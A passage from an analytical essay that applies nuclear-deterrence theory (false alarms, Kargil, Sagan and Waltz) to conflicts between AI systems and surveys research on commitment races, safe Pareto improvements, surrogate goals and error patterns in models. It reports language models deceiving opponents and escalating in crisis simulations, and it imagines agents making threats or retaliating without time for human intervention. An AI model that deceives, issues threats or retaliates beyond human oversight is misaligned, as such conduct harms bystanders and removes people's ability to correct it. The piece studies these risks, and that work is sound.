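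Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Seven months later, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a different fault caused two more false alarms. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, which had changed some zeros to twos in messages about Soviet launches. Brown then warned Carter to expect more false alarms but still relied on people to catch them. Sagan treats the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents and thinks officials who blamed a chip or a tape were avoiding problems in the system's design.

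People were more likely to catch the error in 1979 because tensions were low and officers were sceptical from the start, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out. Suppose a real attack always sets off the alarm, and a false alarm occurs on one night in 1,000. If an officer thinks the chance of an attack that night is one in a million, the alarm should raise it to only about 0.1%. If a crisis has raised the chance to one in 100, the same alarm should raise it to 91%. An ideally rational officer would therefore be much more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, unless there was independent evidence against it.

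The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The warning system showed five American missiles, apparently because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. An optimist can say that Petrov was careful because a mistake would have been so disastrous. A pessimist can reply that another officer might have reported the attack as genuine, although that officer's superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm it.

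### War between two nuclear states

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* examines whether this would bring stability or nuclear war. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants had occupied positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought from May to July 1999 to drive them out, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side. Indian ground forces stayed on their own side of the line, and Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops under American pressure.

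Neither theory fits the Kargil war perfectly. Waltz had written that nuclear states have little incentive to fight because they can make only small gains without risking retaliation. Pakistan fought for a small gain anyway, but the war stayed small, as he would have expected. When both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, smaller wars may seem safer. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox.

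Sagan has written that the prediction of stable deterrence failed in South Asia, and that understanding why requires looking at the interests of groups within each country (quoted in South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week Realism and Nuclear South Asia*). Kargil fits his view of Pakistan's army, which had also attacked India in 1965 to take Kashmir before an expected Indian military build-up. However, no accident or unauthorised launch started a nuclear war in 1999, so Kargil supports his argument about military interests more than his argument about accidents.

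### How much can 77 years prove?

Two or more states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war. If the risk had been the same each year, these would be the chances of such a record and of a nuclear war in the next century:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
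|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The record is good evidence against an annual risk of 4% or more. But someone who started out thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one, even though the two figures imply very different futures.

Counting false alarms doesn't settle the debate either. The National Security Archive's publications describe five between October 1979 and June 1980, including one that reported a missile off the coast of Oregon. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 59% chance that none of the five would have led to war.

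Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This standard is a little too strict for Waltz, who accepted that states might use nuclear weapons one day. He claimed that the weapons make war less likely, and to test that we would need to know how many wars there would have been without them. He also credited the long peace partly to there being only two great powers, and the historical record can't separate that effect from the effect of nuclear weapons.

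### Are AI systems like nuclear states?

Some researchers have applied parts of this debate to AI. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre used Perrow's theory to study weapons that choose their own targets, and warned that weapons of the same type could all fail at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is closer to Waltz. It proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The proposal relies on governments to weigh the consequences, so it doesn't show that AI systems would do the same. Michael Horowitz rejected the comparison with weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), arguing that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine because it has so many uses.

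If Horowitz is right, most conflicts between AI systems won't involve the huge and obvious losses that Waltz's argument relied on. In an earlier example, B could deter A from raiding 10 of B's units by threatening to destroy 12 of A's. If B can identify the raider only 80% of the time, A's expected loss falls to 9.6 units and the raid becomes worthwhile. With the same 80% chance of being identified, the threat of losing 1,000 units would still deter a nuclear attacker that stood to gain 10. Even very large losses may not be enough to deter AI systems, since language models in simulated nuclear crises have often escalated.

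An AI system may find it easier than a state to keep the ability to retaliate, because it can store copies of itself on many servers. But a single software flaw might let an attacker disable all the copies without finding them, whereas the attacker in Waltz's argument has to find every warhead. A system that thinks its rival has found such a flaw has a reason to strike first.

There may also be far more AI systems than nuclear states. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem even in a world with several regional nuclear rivalries. Today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, while 1,000 AI systems would form 499,500. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of fighting on any day, the nine states would average one fight every 76 years, and the AI systems one every two days.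 Many of those fights would probably be minor, so developers could learn from them, which nobody can safely do with nuclear wars.

Speed reduces the chance of catching an error in time. Sagan worried about neighbours such as India and Pakistan because they have less warning time than the superpowers had early in the Cold War. AI agents could exchange hundreds of moves in the six minutes that officers needed in 1979 to reject a false warning of attack. They can also think faster than people, but that may not help if they lack evidence to check a warning against. The officers could reject theirs because separate satellites and radars showed no attack.

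An AI system has no air force or navy competing for money, so some of Sagan's objections may not apply to it. But a company may use many agents, each with its own task and measure of success. An agent scored on how many intrusions it stops might cut off a harmless partner, just as a military unit might pursue its own goals at the country's expense. Sagan relied on civilians to overrule the armed forces, but people could overrule AI agents only if they had time to step in.

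Copies of one model can also share a flaw. Suppose a model mistakes a harmless software update for an attack one time in 100. If it can retaliate only when an unrelated system with the same error rate agrees, and their errors are independent, it will retaliate by mistake one time in 10,000. If the second system is a copy that sees the same data, it will usually make the same mistake, so the rate stays close to one in 100. If 1,000 copies receive the same misleading update, most of them may retaliate at once.

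Sagan suggested that the United States and Russia should copy some newer nuclear states by keeping very small arsenals, storing weapon components apart from the missiles and aircraft, and putting civilians in charge of the warheads. Perrow similarly favoured modular systems, in which a failure in one part is less likely to spread. The equivalent for AI systems might be to delay any retaliation while a system from another developer checks the evidence. A system can risk that delay only if it expects to survive the first attack.

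## Does greater capability replace errors with calculated conflict?

More capable AI systems will probably make fewer of the mistakes that start unwanted fights. But they may also get better at making threats and binding themselves to demands, which can cause fights even when no one makes a mistake. According to this shift hypothesis, calculated conflict replaces error-driven conflict as capability grows. In the commitment race over 100 units of compute, for example, systems that never think of binding themselves don't fight, while ideally rational ones collide 44% of the time.

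A rival hypothesis is that calculated conflict will decline too, because fights are wasteful and very capable agents will find ways to avoid them. Better reasoning alone isn't enough to avoid fights, since ideally rational agents can still fight. Agents also need technical abilities, such as proving facts about themselves and making promises they can't break. Both hypotheses could be right at different times, if systems learn to make credible threats before they learn to avoid the resulting fights.

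### Proof and conditional promises

When A doesn't know B's costs of fighting, it demands 65 units and runs a one-in-five risk of war. But suppose B's costs are low and B can prove this by letting A inspect its code. Both would then do better if A demanded 54 units than if they fought. A would get 54 instead of 35, and B would get 46 instead of 45. If B offered no proof, A could infer that B's costs were high and safely demand 65. Clifton notes that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough to make every agent reveal what it knows.

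Disclosure is riskier if it would expose a weakness. For example, B might have to show A its defences to prove how well it could fight. Clifton suggests that the two systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the systems need to reach a deal.

Conditional commitments can help agents that don't trust each other. In a single round of the raiding game, two ideally rational systems raid each other and get 1 unit each. Suppose each can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other has bound itself to the same rule. If both do this, each gets 3 units. Neither gains by dropping the rule, because the other would then raid it.

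Incompatible demands, like those in the commitment race, are harder to deal with. Each system could promise to drop its demand if it proved incompatible with the other's. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its current research agenda, an opponent that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each system may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

### Clashing without fighting

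Safe Pareto improvements make clashes between agents' demands less harmful without necessarily preventing them. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced these improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). The Center on Long-Term Risk defines them as changes to how agents bargain that make every agent better off, whatever their original strategies were.

People normally have to predict how a game will go before they can say whether an alternative would be better. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, which depends on how they would play. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it is at least as good for both players however they would have played the original game. The players also don't have to agree on a fair split.

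One example is a simulated war. Suppose A and B have both committed to demanding 60 of 100 units. Instead of fighting, they could simulate the fight and give all 100 units to the simulated winner. Each would still have a 50% chance of winning but would not lose 15 units by fighting, so each could expect 50 units instead of 35.

However, this agreement could change what the systems demand. If A is sure that any clash will end in a simulation, it does better by binding itself, whatever B does. It gets 50 instead of 40 if B binds itself, and 60 instead of 50 if B doesn't. A will therefore bind itself every time instead of two-thirds of the time. If B then refuses the simulation and still binds itself two-thirds of the time, the chance of a real fight rises from 44% to 67%.

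The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It suggests that agents should agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. How best to define this condition is still an open question.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that leave the players' incentives unchanged. In their version of Chicken, the two players write down their choices and then carry out an agreed plan for each combination. These are the payoffs, with player 1's first:

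| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. If both dare, a lottery gives them a 5/12 chance of crashing and otherwise has them both swerve. The other improvements rely on an extra move, in which player 2 concedes completely. This gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2, so player 2 would never choose it without an agreement. But it produces a larger total than any other outcome, and player 1 can share the gain. For example, if only player 1 dares, player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 points to player 2.

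This method doesn't work in the compute race, because A and B already share all 100 units whenever they don't fight, so there is no extra gain to divide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld handle such cases by involving an outsider. A and B could agree that if both bind themselves, they will share the compute peacefully but keep only 35 units each and give the other 30 to whoever holds a certain contract. A clash would then leave them as badly off as a fight, so they would have no reason to bind themselves more often.

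They sell this contract to an outsider before the game. With a 4/9 chance of a clash, it is worth about 13.3 units. If they get the full price and split it, each gains about 6.7 units whatever happens, which raises its average from 43.3 to 50 units. The buyer must have no way to influence the game, and A and B must not make any other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price.

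Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between players made improvements available more often. But payments also tended to make agreement on an improvement harder, because players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that renegotiate when their original strategies clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to renegotiate and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the compute race, that would guarantee each system at least 40 units instead of 35. One condition is that agents can verify how the other side would have responded to different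 commitments, which may be hard with a complex AI system.

### Redirecting a threat

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build another safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal, into language models. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives opponents something harmless to threaten. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried out her threat, Bob's business would be unharmed.

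This makes threats less damaging but not less common. In the earlier extortion example, B pays 40% of the time. When B refuses, A loses 5 units and B loses 20, so the average combined loss is 15 units per threat. If B cared as much about A burning 5 of A's own units as about losing 20 itself, A could threaten to burn those 5 units instead. B would still pay 40% of the time, but the average loss would fall to 3 units.

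The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether models responded to both the same way. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much worse than fine-tuning the model to do so. A three-step method worked about as well as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary one, and then answered the translated version without seeing the original. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model. For this to work in practice, the threatener would also have to believe that the agent really cared about the surrogate goal.

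### The power to fight may come first

Clifton argues that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can use these solutions. Early AGIs or their predecessors might not be able to design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or anticipate their own future conflicts. In that case, they would be little better than people at proving their strength or making binding promises.

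Even a system with the necessary skills might not use them in time. If building a more transparent successor is slow and difficult, a system that stops to do it may fall behind its rivals. Some facts may also remain impractical to prove. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on many complex factors, the only way to learn it may be to run simulations of the agent that take a lot of computation.

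Partial progress could make conflict worse. Clifton warns that if commitments become more credible, agents may commit to carrying out threats more often. Similarly, systems in the compute race collided more often when their attempts to commit always worked.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their developers might make crude commitments that rule them out. For example, developers might adopt the sensible-sounding rule that an AI can't change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, that rule would prevent the surviving AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people.

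The little evidence from current models fits Clifton's argument. The language models in Payne's crisis simulation often deceived their opponents, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk reports what it calls anecdotal evidence that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. But skills for conflict could turn out not to develop before skills for cooperation, because some skills serve both. A system that can find flaws in a rival's software might also be able to check whether the rival's commitments are genuine.

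### Do the remaining errors become more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what kinds of errors remain as models improve. They generally had models attempt each task at least 30 times, then split the error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is high if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance is high if its answers are scattered. The researchers' main measure, which they called incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

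The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts still had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already undecided. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

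Among the Qwen3 models, the random share of error fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so the random share grew with size.

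Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objected that "incoherence" was a misleading name for what they had measured. A model that almost never made a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its few errors came mostly from variance rather than bias, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argued that in most of the experiments, the random share of error stayed the same or fell as models got larger.

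One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The team had measured only how consistent a model's errors are across repeated attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues explains that their measure doesn't capture how often errors occur, and that total error falls as models get larger.

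A commenter on the LessWrong post defended the measure's relevance, arguing that a system very good at pursuing the wrong goal should fail consistently because it can identify the best way to achieve that goal. Random failures would therefore be some evidence against that danger, though the commenter thought the paper's evidence was extremely weak.

The random share of error can also grow while both kinds of error shrink. Suppose a small model has a total error of 20, with 12 from bias and 8 from variance, and a larger model has a total error of 5, with 1 from bias and 4 from variance. The random part has halved, but its share of the total has doubled from 40% to 80%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models and models that reasoned at length gave more consistent answers when the wording of a question changed, though many answers still changed.

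None of this directly tests the shift hypothesis, because bias and variance don't correspond to calculated and error-driven conflict. A system that always overestimates its strength is consistent, but the fights it starts are still driven by error. An ideally rational system in the compute race chooses at random whether to bind itself, and that randomness would count as inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues' tasks didn't involve bargaining with other agents, so their results can't show whether threats become more common as models improve.

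### Fewer fights can still do more harm

Arguments about capability and conflict often confuse three quantities: how often errors occur, what share of conflicts they cause, and how much damage each conflict does. The made-up figures below show why the difference matters. Each cell covers 1,000 disputes and adds the number of error-driven fights to the number of calculated ones, then multiplies the sum by the units destroyed per fight:

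| | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculated fights stay rare** | (40 + 5) × 30 = 1,350 | (20 + 5) × 30 = 750 | (5 + 5) × 30 = 300 |
| **Threats arrive before ways to avoid fights** | (40 + 5) × 30 = 1,350 | (20 + 40) × 30 = 1,800 | (5 + 5) × 30 = 300 |
| **Fights become more destructive** | (40 + 5) × 30 = 1,350 | (20 + 5) × 60 = 1,500 | (5 + 5) × 300 = 3,000 |

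As capability grows, fights caused by errors become rarer at the same rate in all three cases, but total damage falls in the first, peaks midway in the second and rises in the third. Errors cause half of the fights at high capability in every case, so you can't judge total damage from that share. In the top row, the share of fights that are calculated grows from 11% to 50% even though their number stays the same, so a growing share doesn't prove that systems are becoming more aggressive.

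Errors can also become rarer but more serious. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a paper on how language models make up facts, predicts that as models get larger, random error will make up a growing share of their total error and become more concentrated in extreme cases. If errors in conflicts followed this pattern, a long period without a serious accident would be only weak evidence that the systems were safe.

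Calculating systems, however, become more cautious as the losses from fighting grow, as in the compute race. If each side would lose 50 units in a fight instead of 15, two ideally rational systems would fight in only 4% of meetings, and the average damage per meeting would fall from 13.3 units to 4. But if accidents start a fight in 1% of meetings regardless of the stakes, the average damage from accidents rises from 0.3 units to 1. As systems become able to do more damage, the few errors that remain could therefore cause a larger share of it.

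This caution covers only losses the systems care about. If a fight would also cut off a city's electricity, that wouldn't make the systems more cautious unless they valued the people living there. Simulating the war instead of fighting it would protect those people even if neither system cared about them.
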